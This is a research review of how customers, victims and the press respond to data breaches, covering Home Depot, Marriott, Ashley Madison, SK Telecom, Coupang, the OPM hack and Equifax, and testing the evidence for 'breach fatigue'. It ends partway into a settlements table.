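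More seriously, the comparison cancels out any loss common to both groups. If every store had lost 8 percent of its debit card sales, the estimate would still be zero. Customers without a Lowe's nearby could have gone to a local hardware store or put off a project. Hydari and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a decline in Home Depot's revenue, but their method measures only the extra decline where a Lowe's was close.

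Debit card records from a single bank also show only part of what people bought. In RSA's survey that November, about half of consumers said they were leaving their debit cards at home more often. Home Depot customers who kept shopping there but switched to credit cards or cash would have disappeared from the bank's records. If they switched at every store, the comparison would have missed the change.

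The result still suggests that most Home Depot customers didn't stay merely because the nearest Lowe's was too far away. Hydari and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that news of one breach barely raises a customer's estimate of the chance of another at the same company. Moving to Lowe's would then give little protection, and a sensible customer might have stayed even after the first retail breach. Home Depot doesn't seem to have expected many customers to leave. On September 18 it warned investors about liabilities, litigation and the cost of repairs, but not about lost customers.

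Hydari and colleagues argue that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective because they rely on companies' fear of losing revenue. They point out that the malware used against Home Depot was a variant of the malware used against Target a year earlier, and that Target's disclosure apparently didn't lead Home Depot to protect itself. Estimates from one breach, with such wide intervals, are weak evidence for a conclusion about all disclosure laws.

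### Paying cash in India

In *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) studied how customers paid on a leading online food delivery platform in India that accepted both digital payments and cash. A breach had exposed customers' names, email addresses and passwords, but no payment data. Digital payments fell by about 9 percent relative to cash payments immediately after the breach, and the gap had disappeared three months later.

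The 9 percent is easy to misread as a loss of business. A customer who switches to cash lowers digital payments and raises cash payments, so each switch widens the gap twice. Suppose the platform had taken 100 rupees in each form before the breach and customers then moved 4.7 rupees from digital to cash. Digital payments would be 95.3 and cash payments 104.7, and

95.3 / 104.7 ≈ 0.91

which is a relative fall of 9 percent with no change in total spending. The real split between cash and digital payments need not have been even, but the example shows that fewer than one in twenty digital payments might have moved. This is the same problem that ruled out Lowe's as a comparison group for Home Depot.

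Agarwal and colleagues found only weak, short-lived changes in how many customers joined or quit the platform after the breach. People who mostly paid digitally were less likely to quit, even though they had more reason to worry about payment security. They switched to cash for a while, then went back to paying digitally.

The researchers conclude that the convenience of digital payment outweighed the security risk. That is plausible, since paying cash is a small nuisance with every order. But some customers may have changed their passwords in the meantime, which would have removed much of the danger and given them good reason to go back. Payment records can't show which customers did this and which stopped thinking about the risk.

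The exact size of the reaction is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, *Privacy versus Convenience* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), put the fall at between 4.6 and 7.5 percent. Both versions report that the gap closed after three months and that breaches at a bank and an online grocery store had even weaker effects. Those weaker effects are not a sign of fatigue, because the companies offered different services to different customers, and changing banks is more trouble than paying a delivery driver in cash.

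### Breached customers and unbreached ones

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) makes a more direct comparison, between customers of the same retailer whose information was exposed in a breach and those whose information was not. The retailer sold through several channels, such as stores and a website. Spending by the exposed customers fell significantly relative to the rest, and they moved their purchases to channels the breach had not affected. According to Hydari and colleagues' account of the study, the fall in spending wore off over time.

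Moving to another channel is a precaution much like paying cash in India. When customers switch, records from the breached channel alone would overstate the retailer's losses, while its total sales would not show part of the reaction. Home Depot's customers had less opportunity to switch, because more than 95 percent of its revenue came from stores.

Janakiraman and colleagues also found that the retailer's most frequent customers reacted least. Frequent shoppers probably get more breach notices, so their loyalty could look like fatigue.

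A similar recovery followed a much larger breach at a hotel company. Molitor, who studies information technology at Fordham University, used difference-in-differences to examine the breach, which exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months after the disclosure and then recovered. The description fits Marriott, which announced in November 2018 that hackers had accessed information on as many as 383 million guests, including at least 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers, according to Fortune (2024).

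Molitor suggests that people pay limited attention to privacy. Revenue alone can't confirm that, because most people stay in hotels only occasionally. The guests whose bookings restored revenue in the third month may not have been the ones who stayed away in the first two, some of whom may never have come back.

### A breach with a lot to lose

Stolen card numbers cause limited harm, since a bank can replace the card. Turjeman and Feinberg, in *When the Data Are Out*, examined a breach that could end marriages. They followed about 43,000 men in the United States who paid to use a matchmaking site for people seeking affairs. The paper doesn't name the site, but the details fit Ashley Madison. Hackers breached that site in July 2015 and released the private information of 37 million people, according to PsyPost's *The psychology of Ashley Madison and the science of online infidelity*.

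The breach affected every user, so Turjeman and Feinberg compared each group of users with people who had joined earlier. For example, they compared men who had been members for ten weeks when the news broke with earlier members in their own eleventh week, before the breach. This accounts for how people's activity changes the longer they use a site. They then used machine learning to match users with similar histories. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of users who did each thing in a given week.

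| Activity | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

In normal weeks, roughly 25 to 35 percent of users searched, so a 3.4-point fall means about one searcher in ten stopped. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) describes the overall reduction as surprisingly modest for such a site after so much publicity. Married men reacted more strongly than single men.

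Turjeman and Feinberg see hints that life was returning to normal by the third week, but their estimates only partly support this. Messaging had recovered slightly and searching had not recovered at all. They tried four other methods for the later weeks or the first jump, which gave effects of different sizes, but none of those that reached the third week showed searching recovering. Photo deletion did return to normal, but users who have deleted their photos can't delete them again, so we can't infer much from this about whether they had stopped worrying. Because the estimates cover only three weeks, they are weaker evidence of fading than the hotel or food delivery studies.

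The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*, written by researchers who had studied customers after a breach, reports that one-third returned without changing their passwords and more than half returned after making some changes. The article acknowledges that nobody knows why customers return, but suggests that a likely explanation is privacy fatigue, a belief that trying to keep data secure online is futile. This belief is closer to resignation than to habituation.

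### What people say they did

Surveys usually show more customers leaving after a breach than sales data do. The highest figures come from a 2016 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, as reported by RetailWire. In that survey, 19 percent of consumers said they would stop shopping at a retailer after a hack, and 33 percent said they would stay away for at least three months. These are predictions about a hypothetical breach, and no retailer in the studies above lost close to that share of its business.

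People's memories of what they did are a better guide. RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,038 American adults in May and June 2015, less than a year after the Home Depot disclosure. Of those who had ever been notified of a breach, 11 percent said they had stopped dealing with the breached company. If 11 percent of Home Depot's debit card customers had abandoned the stores near a Lowe's, and nobody had abandoned the others, visits to the stores near a Lowe's would have fallen by about 11 percent relative to the others. The estimate for visits rules out a drop that large, but the estimate for sales does not.

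The two findings are compatible, though, because many people who shopped at Home Depot that autumn had not lost any card data, and some people who say they stopped dealing with a company may have gone back later. RAND's figure also covers every kind of organization. Lillian Ablon, who led the study, noted that shoppers can always choose another retailer, but changing a health insurer, a mortgage company or an employer is harder. Most respondents had little wish to punish the company anyway, since 77 percent were highly satisfied with its response.

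RAND also cites as evidence against breach fatigue that 62 percent accepted offers of free credit monitoring. A single survey can't show whether that share had been higher before. The reasons for declining are more informative, and included the time needed to register, distrust of the company or the notification service, and already having the same service. Someone who accepted monitoring after one breach has no need to accept it again after the next, so acceptance could decline as notices accumulate even if people remained just as concerned. Notices were already accumulating when *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) found that 51 percent of people who recalled a notice in the previous year had received at least two.

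### Customers who did leave

Recent breaches in South Korea led many customers to leave. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, was hacked in April 2025. By July 14, 835,214 customers had left, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 160,000 Leave SK Telecom During Penalty Waiver Period*. Its market share fell from 40.08 percent in April to 39.29 percent in May, its first time below 40 percent, according to government figures reported in Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom's Market Share Falls Below 40% After Hacking Incident*.

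Part of that total is ordinary churn, the customers a carrier loses every month. SK Telecom's average monthly churn was 1.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent a year later, according to a Korean news report by 안 (2026), in *[현장] "벼랑 끝에서 신뢰 정상으로"⋯학계가 주목한 SKT의 '신뢰 회복 1년'*. If the later rate is normal, about half of the departures in the spring of 2025 would have happened anyway. But the later rate may be unusually low because the customers most willing to switch had already left.

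The cost of leaving clearly affected when customers left. From July 5 to July 14, SK Telecom waived the penalty for ending a contract early. Daily departures to its two main rivals rose from 10,660 on the first day to 42,027 on the last. In all, 166,441 customers left for those rivals, a net loss of 79,171 after subtracting those who switched the other way. Some had probably wanted to leave since April and had been waiting for a free exit. Others may have used the waiver to get a better deal, so the surge may reflect more than anger about the breach.

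Customer losses were smaller at Coupang, an online retailer that disclosed a breach in November 2025. The breach affected more than 37 million customers, according to The Korea Times' *Coupang swings to Q3 loss on warehouse fire-related costs* (2026). It exposed no financial data, but customers removed saved payment methods and changed passwords, and some deleted their accounts, according to Inside Retail Asia's *When trust breaks* (2026). Active customers in its main business fell from 24.7 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 24.6 million in the fourth. The number fell to 23.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Punjab Kesari's *Coupang swings to net loss in Q1 amid fallout from data breach*.

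The number was back at 24.7 million by the second quarter of 2026, within a year of the breach, and reached 25.2 million in the third, according to another Korean report, *쿠팡Inc, 영업손실 6423억원…화재 손실 3540억원 제외해도 적자* (구, 2026). The third-quarter figure was only 2 percent higher than a year earlier, whereas Coupang's customer numbers had been growing by 8 percent a year when the breach happened. At that rate, the company would have had about 26.7 million customers, although growth might have slowed without a breach.

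New customers also account for part of the recovery. Coupang's founder, Bom Kim, said in November 2026 that paid memberships had reached a record because old members were returning and new ones were joining, but that a small group who left after the breach had still not come back (구, 2026, *김범석 쿠팡Inc 의장 "와우 회원 역대 최대…내년 수익성 회복"*). The company also spent heavily on vouchers and marketing to win people back. A recovery that depends on vouchers and new customers differs from one where the original customers lose interest in the breach.

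### From one breach to the next

The evidence that customers' reactions fade is fairly consistent. Revenue recovered after about two months at the hotel company, and payments returned to normal within three months on the food delivery platform. Churn depended more on the service and on how difficult or expensive it was to leave than on the breach. But each study measured the reaction to one breach, or to breaches at unrelated companies, so none can show whether customers would have reacted less the next time.

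The available findings on Target and Home Depot don't establish that customers became fatigued, because the two breaches were studied in different ways. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018) lists reduced customer traffic among the reasons that Target's operating earnings fell by nearly 30 percent after its breach. Home Depot's breach was larger, came nine months later and had no detectable effect on store visits. However, the figure for Target has no comparison group, and the method used for Home Depot would have missed a fall across the whole chain. A fair test would apply the same method to both, for example by comparing Target stores with and without a close competitor.

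In South Korea, the second wave of departures was at least as large as the first. KT, another carrier, waived its exit fees until January 13, 2026, after a breach. About 270,000 customers left, and almost three-quarters of them went to SK Telecom, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom claws back mobile subs as KT suffers*. KT lost roughly 50,000 more customers than SK Telecom had lost during its own waiver, over a similar number of days, The Korea Times (2026) reports. If customers had grown indifferent to breaches, fewer should have left. But SK Telecom was offering aggressive incentives to new customers, which could have increased departures even if concern about breaches had declined. That so many people joined a carrier that hackers had breached the previous spring suggests that price mattered a great deal.

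Comparing two breaches at the same company would avoid some of these differences. Marriott had another breach in early 2020, but it affected an estimated 5.2 million guests, a small fraction of the number affected by the earlier one, and the pandemic was emptying hotels at the time. Even under better conditions, some of the customers who mind breaches most would have left after the first one.

Comparing people with different histories within a single breach avoids that problem. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market* (2022) makes a similar comparison using credit freezes, which stop lenders from seeing a person's credit file. In the first quarter after the Equifax breach, earlier victims of identity theft placed fewer new freezes than earlier victims of data breaches, but they placed more in the following quarters. A study of the first quarter alone would have missed this reversal.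 A test that groups a retailer's customers by their earlier breach notices would also have to track spending long enough to see who came back.

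## The US personnel office breach, 2015: how long the public and the press paid attention

Sales and payment records don't show whether a customer has lost interest in breaches or never heard about the latest one. Researchers have measured attention more directly with tweets, browsing histories and counts of news stories.

The study most directly about breach fatigue concerns the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. OPM announced on June 4, 2015 that hackers had broken into its systems. Bachura, Valecha and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Public Response to Data Breaches*, put the theft at 4.2 million personnel files, 21.5 million background investigation files and 5.6 million fingerprint records. The background files included the form that people fill out to get a security clearance, which also covers their friends and relatives. James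 Comey, then director of the FBI, noted that his own form described his siblings, his five children and every place he had lived since he was 18. Nobody can replace that information the way a bank replaces a card number. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali considered the breach important enough to divide their share price data at June 2015.

### Two months of tweets

Bachura and colleagues bought 18,764 tweets containing the hashtag #OPMHack, posted by 8,379 users between June 4 and July 31, 2015, an average of about 330 tweets a day. They picked out six news events and measured how much the number of tweets fell on the day after each.

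| Date | News | Fall in tweets the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 8 | Press reports that the stolen files held many kinds of personal data | 35% on average for the first four events |
| Friday, June 12 | OPM announces a second breach, possibly of security clearance data | |
| Tuesday, June 16 | OPM's director confirms the loss of clearance data | |
| Wednesday, June 24 | OPM's chief information officer plays down warnings from 2014 | |
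| Thursday, July 9 | OPM puts the number of stolen background files at 21.5 million | 84% for the last two events |
| Friday, July 10 | The director resigns | |

Iowa State University's *Combating data breach fatigue*, a 2018 press release about the study, describes the 35 percent as the drop after the news first broke, but the figure is an average over four events, the earliest four days after the announcement. Rui Chen, one of the researchers, says in the release that the quick drop-off suggests acceptance or apathy, "as would be expected with the onset of breach fatigue."

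The researchers also used software that scores emotion by counting words. Anxiety was high at first, a long period of anger followed, and sadness spiked before activity fell for good. They interpret this pattern as an adapted version of the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief. In their version, anxiety replaces denial, there is no bargaining stage because the public had nobody to bargain with, and the last stage is still acceptance.

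Acceptance is the weakest part of the model, because the evidence for it is a decline in negative emotion. People eventually stop tweeting about any news story, so almost any story would seem to end in acceptance. The order of the earlier emotions may also depend on a small number of messages. About 5,600 of the records came from just 600 distinct tweets that users had retweeted often, so one popular sad message could produce a spike in sadness.

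To compare victims with everyone else, the researchers searched for phrases such as "they lost my data" and checked other tweets by hand. The 140 victims they identified were no more anxious or angry than other users but were sadder (p = 0.042). This is thin evidence because the researchers tested three emotions, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017. The search phrases could also have created part of the difference if the software counts "lost" as a sad word, and many users in the comparison group may have been victims who didn't mention it.

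### Whether the faster drop shows fatigue

The 84 percent figure seems to refer to a single drop. The resignation came the day after the July 9 announcement, so the drop most likely happened between Friday, July 10 and Saturday, July 11. Users tweeted less at weekends throughout the period, but this can't fully explain the drop. June 12 was also a Friday, and the first four drops had a mean and median of 35 percent, so the largest of them was at most about 70 percent unless tweeting rose after one of the events. The resignation also gave the story an ending, so people had less reason to check for news.

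A percentage drop also depends on the height of the peak. Suppose 100 people tweet about the breach on an ordinary day, and the number always returns to 100 the day after a news event.

| Tweets on the day of the news | Tweets the next day | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | 100 | 35% |
| 625 | 100 | 84% |

In this invented example, the steeper drop follows the stronger reaction. The number of stolen background files and the director's resignation were big news on consecutive days, so a high peak then would be unsurprising. Successively smaller peaks would be clearer evidence of habituation than steeper drops.

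Even if interest did wane faster in July than in June, the tweets would show only that interest in a single breach faded. *An exploration of public reaction to the OPM data breach notifications*, an earlier paper by researchers at the same two universities, likewise asks whether people become apathetic as more information about that one breach arrives.

A test of habituation would need tweets about several comparable breaches and about other news stories of similar size, such as government scandals without stolen data. If attention to those other stories faded just as quickly, or had shortened just as much over the years, the cause would not be specific to breaches. The OPM study includes neither set of tweets.

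The press release makes a stronger claim about fatigue than Bachura and colleagues do in their conclusion. They say they cannot yet test for fatigue directly, and propose checking whether victims accept protection such as credit monitoring. OPM later awarded a $416 million contract for such services, which millions of federal employees and contractors were using, according to Nextgov. Such wide use doesn't suggest general apathy.

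Most people who tweet about a breach are probably not its victims, and victims can behave very differently. *How data breaches affect consumer credit*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, found that some people whose data was exposed in a breach checked their credit files or froze access to them, while people who could have heard of the breach only through the news hardly responded. A decline in public conversation is therefore weak evidence that victims have stopped protecting themselves.

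### How many people read about breaches at all

Twitter users who add a hashtag have already shown an interest. *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) instead studied 303 people who had let researchers record the browsing on their home computers. It covered six widely publicized incidents that became public between 2015 and 2017. Four were breaches of customer data, at Equifax, Yahoo, Uber and Ashley Madison. The others were the Panama Papers, a leak from an offshore law firm, and WannaCry, an attack that locked people's computers and demanded a ransom.

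Only 48 of the 303 participants (16 percent) opened a page about any of the six breaches. The breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, had the most readers, with 26, and Uber's had the fewest, with four. Participants who were affected often didn't read about the breach. Fifteen of the 59 who had logged in to sites that show Equifax credit reports read about the Equifax breach. Only one of the 48 who had entered a Yahoo password read about Yahoo's, even though it had exposed every account.

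Breach news seems to reach people who already follow technology. Participants who knew a programming language, visited more technical pages or described themselves as alert to security problems were more likely to read about an incident, as were older participants. Education, income and gender made no clear difference. Bhagavatula and colleagues report that knowing a programming language raised the odds of reading by about 15 percent, but the true gap looks much larger. If the printed coefficients described odds, the model would predict that roughly half the participants read about an incident. The coefficients fit far better as changes in probability, which would mean that participants who knew a programming language at any level were about 14 percentage points more likely to read about an incident, other things equal.

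Participants could also have read about the incidents on their phones. In a follow-up survey, 109 people from the same monitoring project estimated that they did 57 percent of their browsing on the monitored computer. Bhagavatula and colleagues conclude that the share of likely Equifax victims who read about the breach could be as high as 36 percent rather than 25, but dividing 25 by 0.57 gives 44 percent, which is still less than half. In the survey, 38 percent recalled reading about the Equifax breach online or visiting the company's website, and 8 percent recalled reading about Yahoo's. For comparison, 8 percent claimed to be at least moderately familiar with an Airbnb breach that the researchers had made up.

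These records can miss people who learned of a breach from a headline or a television report without opening a page about it. The sample was also unusual, with a median age of 29 and nearly half of it students. Still, the records make it harder to blame inaction on too much breach news, since many people may have failed to act because they hadn't read about the breach. They may also have skipped the stories because earlier ones had worn them out, which a study that begins in late 2014 can't rule out.

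The paper includes a small test of habituation. Bhagavatula and colleagues counted the actions participants took after first reading about an incident, such as opening more articles about it or trying to freeze their credit. People who had already read about other incidents took slightly more actions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.237). Only 13 people read about more than one incident, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. It also leaves out people who read about one breach and ignored all later ones, and they would be the best example of fatigue.

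The type of data stolen mattered more. Readers took an average of 5.35 follow-up actions after the Equifax breach, which exposed Social Security numbers, and 0.5 after the Yahoo breach, which exposed passwords. These counts exclude password changes, the most obvious precaution after the Yahoo breach. With only one breach of each kind, the gap may reflect something else about Equifax, but it is what one would expect if people do more when more is at stake.

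### Counting news stories

The idea that journalists had grown bored with breaches predates the 2014 surveys. *Where did the breach go?* (Shettler, 2010) tried to explain why the number of reported data losses had fallen sharply in 2009. Shettler worked with the Open Security Foundation, which kept a database of such incidents, and listed possible explanations that included breaches becoming "passé" for the media, better security, less reporting by organizations, and solar flares. *Breach media reports down* (IAPP, 2010), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, cites the foundation's finding that the global media reported about 1,000 breaches a month from 2005 to 2008 and about 500 a month after that.

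Those figures probably count news stories rather than breaches, since the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had found only about 440 exposures in the United States by the end of 2006, and Shettler had charted monthly Google News results for the phrase "data breach". The starting point was also unusual. Erickson and Howard's *A Case of Mistaken Identity?* collected 589 incidents from news accounts and found more in 2005 and 2006 than in the previous 25 years combined. Coverage could have fallen after that because journalists were bored or because there was less to report.

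If the press lost interest in data breaches in 2009, that interest had returned by 2014. The consulting firm Deloitte searched Factiva, a news archive, and found 4,023 stories about data breaches in 2012, 5,474 in 2013 and 24,105 in the first ten months of 2014, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spike in Data Breach News Stories Hits Public Confidence*. That is about five times as many stories per month in 2014 as in 2013. Deloitte's Peter Gooch nevertheless warned of breach fatigue, partly because publicity has usually died down by the time victims feel the harm. His warning was about the public, and the figures show no sign of fatigue among journalists.

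Coverage of cybersecurity in general remained high after the breach. GDELT Project's *TV News Mentions Of Cyber Accelerated Since December 2014 But Not Soaring* shows that mentions of "cyber" and related words on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News jumped in December 2014 and stayed above their earlier level for nearly a decade. Sean Aday of George Washington University found a similar increase in major US media from 2014 to 2017. Most of the stories reported an event such as a hack, and few discussed policy. In an interview with the Hewlett Foundation, which commissioned the study, Aday cites earlier research that event-driven stories make audiences more likely to hold individuals responsible for problems and less likely to see a role for government. Steady coverage of this kind could encourage resignation even if audiences don't tire of it.

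Totals like these don't show whether interest in each breach declined. If 100 breaches get ten stories each one year and 400 get five each a few years later, the total doubles while the coverage of a typical breach halves. The relevant measure is articles per breach, compared across years for breaches of similar size.

Han, Pollock and Paruchuri studied 224 breaches at publicly traded US companies from 2015 to 2018 and followed the coverage of each for two weeks. The Strategic Management Society's summary, *When does corporate misconduct become scandal*, reports that only 36 percent received any media attention. Coverage depended heavily on the company. In September 2018, Facebook and the education company Chegg disclosed breaches of roughly 50 million and 40 million users' data. The major newspapers covered Facebook's, but only the specialist press covered Chegg's. Large breaches at companies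 with a strong business reputation received 12.6 more articles a day. The summary gives no trend over the four years, and a simple year-to-year comparison could mistake a change in which companies were breached for a change in journalists' interest.

Novelty also seems to attract coverage. In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Maschmeyer and Smeets examined hacking operations reported by security companies and found that those exploiting flaws unknown to the software's maker received more coverage. Journalists who had habituated to ordinary attacks might well behave this way, but such flaws are also a sign of a capable attacker, and editors have always preferred new things to familiar ones.

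None of this research tracks the number of articles per breach over many years while adjusting for breach size, so the claim that the press has lost interest in breaches is based on impressions. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* may eventually help test the claim for Europe, since it records which cyber incidents the media there report and which appear only in other sources. Its data begin in January 2023, about 13 years after Shettler wondered whether breaches were passé.

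## Equifax, 2017: a breach that people could not walk away from

The Equifax breach attracted the most readers of the six incidents in the browsing study. Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which compile records of people's loans, credit cards and late payments and sell them to lenders, landlords and other businesses. According to *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market Behavior* (Blascak and Toh, 2022), hackers had access to Equifax's data from mid-May through July 2017, and the company announced the breach on September 7. The stolen data included names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses. About 147 million people, almost half of the US population, were potential victims.

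The victims could not leave Equifax, because lenders send the bureaus information about their own customers. Almost everyone who has used credit has a file without having asked for one, and nobody can opt out. The bureau's paying customers are mainly the businesses that buy the reports. The victims' reaction therefore has to be measured by their efforts to protect themselves rather than by customer losses. Their best protection against fraudulent new accounts was a credit freeze. At the time, victims had to request a freeze from each of the three bureaus separately, and they typically paid $5 to $10 for each request and again to lift each freeze, though some states banned the fees.

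### Twenty-four interviews

Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 Americans in January and February 2018 for *I've Got Nothing to Lose*. They advertised the study as one about personal finance and credit bureaus to avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about the breach. The participants were 21 to 68 years old and had a wide range of incomes but were better educated than average.

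Most of them (20) had heard that one of the big credit bureaus had suffered a breach, and 19 named identity theft as a likely consequence. But 17 did not assume that the breach would affect them personally, and 14 had done nothing to protect themselves.

Only four people had a credit freeze. One had paid for freezes at all three major bureaus after the breach, and another already had free freezes at all three because of an earlier breach. The third had a freeze only at Equifax, which offered it for free, and the fourth had one only at a smaller bureau.

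Some participants didn't understand what they could do. Half thought a credit freeze meant freezing their credit cards. Others doubted that protection was worth paying for, or believed thieves would go after richer people. Six were reassured because they had noticed nothing wrong since the breach, although a thief can still use a stolen Social Security number years later.

One woman said nobody could hurt her because her credit record was already so bad. Zou and colleagues call this the "I've got nothing to lose" fallacy, and cite a 2013 survey in which middle-income households were the most likely victims of identity theft. The woman had also once disputed charges on her record and got little help from the bureaus. "I feel powerless to try to get that stuff off," she said. "I just give up." She was resigned as well as convinced that she had nothing to lose, which shows that one person can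 have several reasons for doing nothing.

Little in these interviews suggests that earlier breaches had worn people out. Only three participants could correctly describe a fraud alert, which tells lenders to check an applicant's identity more carefully, and all three had learned about it after an earlier breach. With 24 interviews, the study is better evidence of which reasons people have than of how common each reason is.

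### Fatigue, resignation and inevitability

In 2016 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a broader condition they called security fatigue. People grow tired of staying constantly alert, taking protective measures and trying to understand online security, and as a result they become resigned and feel they have lost control. The researchers reanalyzed 40 interviews from 2011 with ordinary computer users and found signs of security fatigue in 25, according to the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016).

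The original interviews weren't about fatigue, so the interviewers had not prompted people to complain of it. But the fatigue category is very broad. It covers a person who felt "desensitized" to virus warnings, which sounds like habituation, and another who invited hackers to steal an email about blueberry muffins, which sounds more like a judgment that there was little to lose. The interviews took place two years before the Target breach, so they aren't evidence that the famous retail breaches caused the weariness.

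The NIST researchers recommend giving people fewer security decisions and designing security measures consistently. That should help people who are exhausted, but consistent design could make habituation worse, because people in the warning experiments paid less attention to warnings that always looked the same.

Choi, Park and Jung (2018) define privacy fatigue more narrowly, as emotional exhaustion combined with cynicism. In their survey, fatigue was more closely related to people's privacy behavior than their level of concern was, but a single survey can't show what caused the fatigue. Chisam and colleagues use the same definition and propose that customers carry their fatigue into the next breach and respond less to it. That would be breach fatigue in the full sense, but their survey covered only the AT&T breach, so it couldn't test this proposal.

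Draper and Turow (2019) put more of the blame on companies. They describe digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to, and argue that companies cultivate this feeling, for example through confusing privacy policies. In a 2015 national survey led by Turow, 58 percent of Americans agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. Agreeing with the first statement distinguishes resigned people from indifferent ones.

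Showing that companies cause the feeling is harder, since people might conclude that they have little control simply because it is true. Equifax gave victims reasons to feel helpless, though this doesn't prove that it wanted them to give up. Its website gave inconsistent answers about who was affected, and the company once tweeted the wrong web address. It also tried to bar anyone who accepted its free credit monitoring from joining a class action.

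In the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey for its 2025 report, people who ignored a breach notice cited fatigue about as often as helplessness. The published reasons don't show whether those who cited fatigue still wanted more control over their data.

Perceived inevitability, the belief that breaches will happen whatever anyone does, can have a different effect from resignation. Someone may freeze her credit because she expects more breaches, just as people in flood zones buy insurance. But she has less reason to punish the breached company, since its competitors will probably lose her data too. Many victims in the Ponemon Institute's 2014 survey gave this belief as a reason for staying with the company, but they may still have been protecting themselves.

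### What a cheap remedy would reveal

Inaction can also be a sound judgment. As Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, point out, it can be rational not to learn about a service's security if learning costs more than a better choice would save. Blascak and Toh apply similar reasoning to precautions. In their model, someone takes a precaution if

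τ × P × L > C

where τ is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents, P is the chance of fraud as the person sees it, L is the possible loss and C is the cost of the precaution, including time and trouble.

Zou and colleagues cite $1,343 as an average loss for identity theft victims in 2014. Suppose a victim thinks she has a 2 percent chance of losing that much, and that credit freezes would prevent 80 percent of such losses. The freezes are then worth 0.8 × 0.02 × $1,343 ≈ $21 to her. She won't pay $30 to freeze her credit at three bureaus, but she will do it for free if the paperwork isn't too annoying. A resigned person may think that freezes prevent only 5 percent of such losses, which makes them worth about $1 to him, so removing the fee makes little difference.

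The table extends this reasoning to other explanations for inaction.

| Explanation | Why the person does nothing | Likely effect of a cheap remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound judgment | The precaution costs more than it is worth | Many people use it |
| Indifference | Losing the data doesn't matter to them | Few use it, unless it pays cash |
| Resignation | They think nothing will help | Few use it until they see that it works |
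| Exhaustion | Even a free precaution feels like too much work | Few sign up, but many would accept automatic protection |
| Habituation | They no longer notice the offer | More use it if the notice looks different |

Credit freezes became more common after the Equifax breach. Blascak and Toh used anonymized credit records for about 12 million people and found that the average share with a freeze rose from 0.7 percent before the breach to 2.8 percent after it. New freezes remained above their earlier level through the end of 2018, whereas the increase after a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax agency lasted only two quarters. Fatigue would predict a shorter response to the later breach, though the Equifax breach was also far larger.

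Still, more than 97 percent of people had no freeze. The fee can't be the main reason, because these records cover freezes at Equifax, which made them free after the breach. Some people may have thought a freeze at Equifax alone was pointless, since thieves could still use their files at the other two bureaus. A federal law made freezes free at all three bureaus from September 21, 2018, but Blascak and Toh expect fee waivers to have only a limited effect. They suggest that breached companies enroll victims in protection automatically and let them opt out.

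Surveys can produce very different results. Experian's *A Year After the Equifax Breach, Are You Protecting Your Data?* cites an Identity Theft Resource Center survey in which 56 percent of Equifax victims said they had placed a freeze. People who answered the survey may have been unusually worried about identity theft. Some may also have meant something else by "freeze", as half of Zou and colleagues' participants did.

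The credit records also allow a rough test of fatigue. In 2015, hackers stole similar data from the health insurer Anthem. Blascak and Toh treated everyone in the nine most affected states as a victim of that breach and compared them with people who had probably escaped both it and serious identity theft. In the quarter of the Equifax announcement, the increase in new freezes was about 0.3 percentage points larger among residents of those states, whereas fatigue would have made it smaller. The gap had closed by the end of 2018.

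Only about 37 percent of the nine states' residents were Anthem victims, so the comparison may understate the effect of an earlier breach. The states could also differ in other ways, such as how local media covered Equifax. Blascak and Toh suggest that victims of the earlier breach had learned how to place a freeze, which made it easier to do again. Residents of the nine states closed slightly fewer credit card accounts than other people did. Perhaps they had seen one breach pass without fraud and judged the next one less dangerous, which would be repricing.

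The legal settlement later gave victims another low-cost remedy, a choice between credit monitoring and a cash payment of up to $125. About 3.3 million people had claimed the monitoring by the time the court approved the settlement, according to Top Class Actions. That was roughly 2 percent of those affected. So many chose cash that the payments fell far below $125, as ClassAction.org explains in *The Biggest Takeaways from the Historic $671 Million Equifax Data Breach Settlement*.

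The people who asked for cash were evidently not too exhausted to file a claim. But cash appeals to indifferent people as well as angry ones, and those who turned down the monitoring may have had different reasons. Some already had it, and one of Zou and colleagues' participants had refused Equifax's earlier offer because he didn't trust the company with any more of his information.

### How officials reacted

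By the end of September 2017, Equifax's chief executive, chief information officer and chief security officer had all left. Congressional committees questioned the former chief executive, Richard Smith, in October. People and financial institutions filed more than 300 class actions over the breach, according to the law firm Willkie.

These cases took years to produce a penalty. In September 2018, the consumer group PIRG complained in *Equifax Breach* that the company had still faced no consequences. A federal court approved the main settlement on January 13, 2020, and the first payments went out in December 2022, according to the Equifax Data Breach Settlement website.

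| Part of the settlements | Amount |
|---|---|
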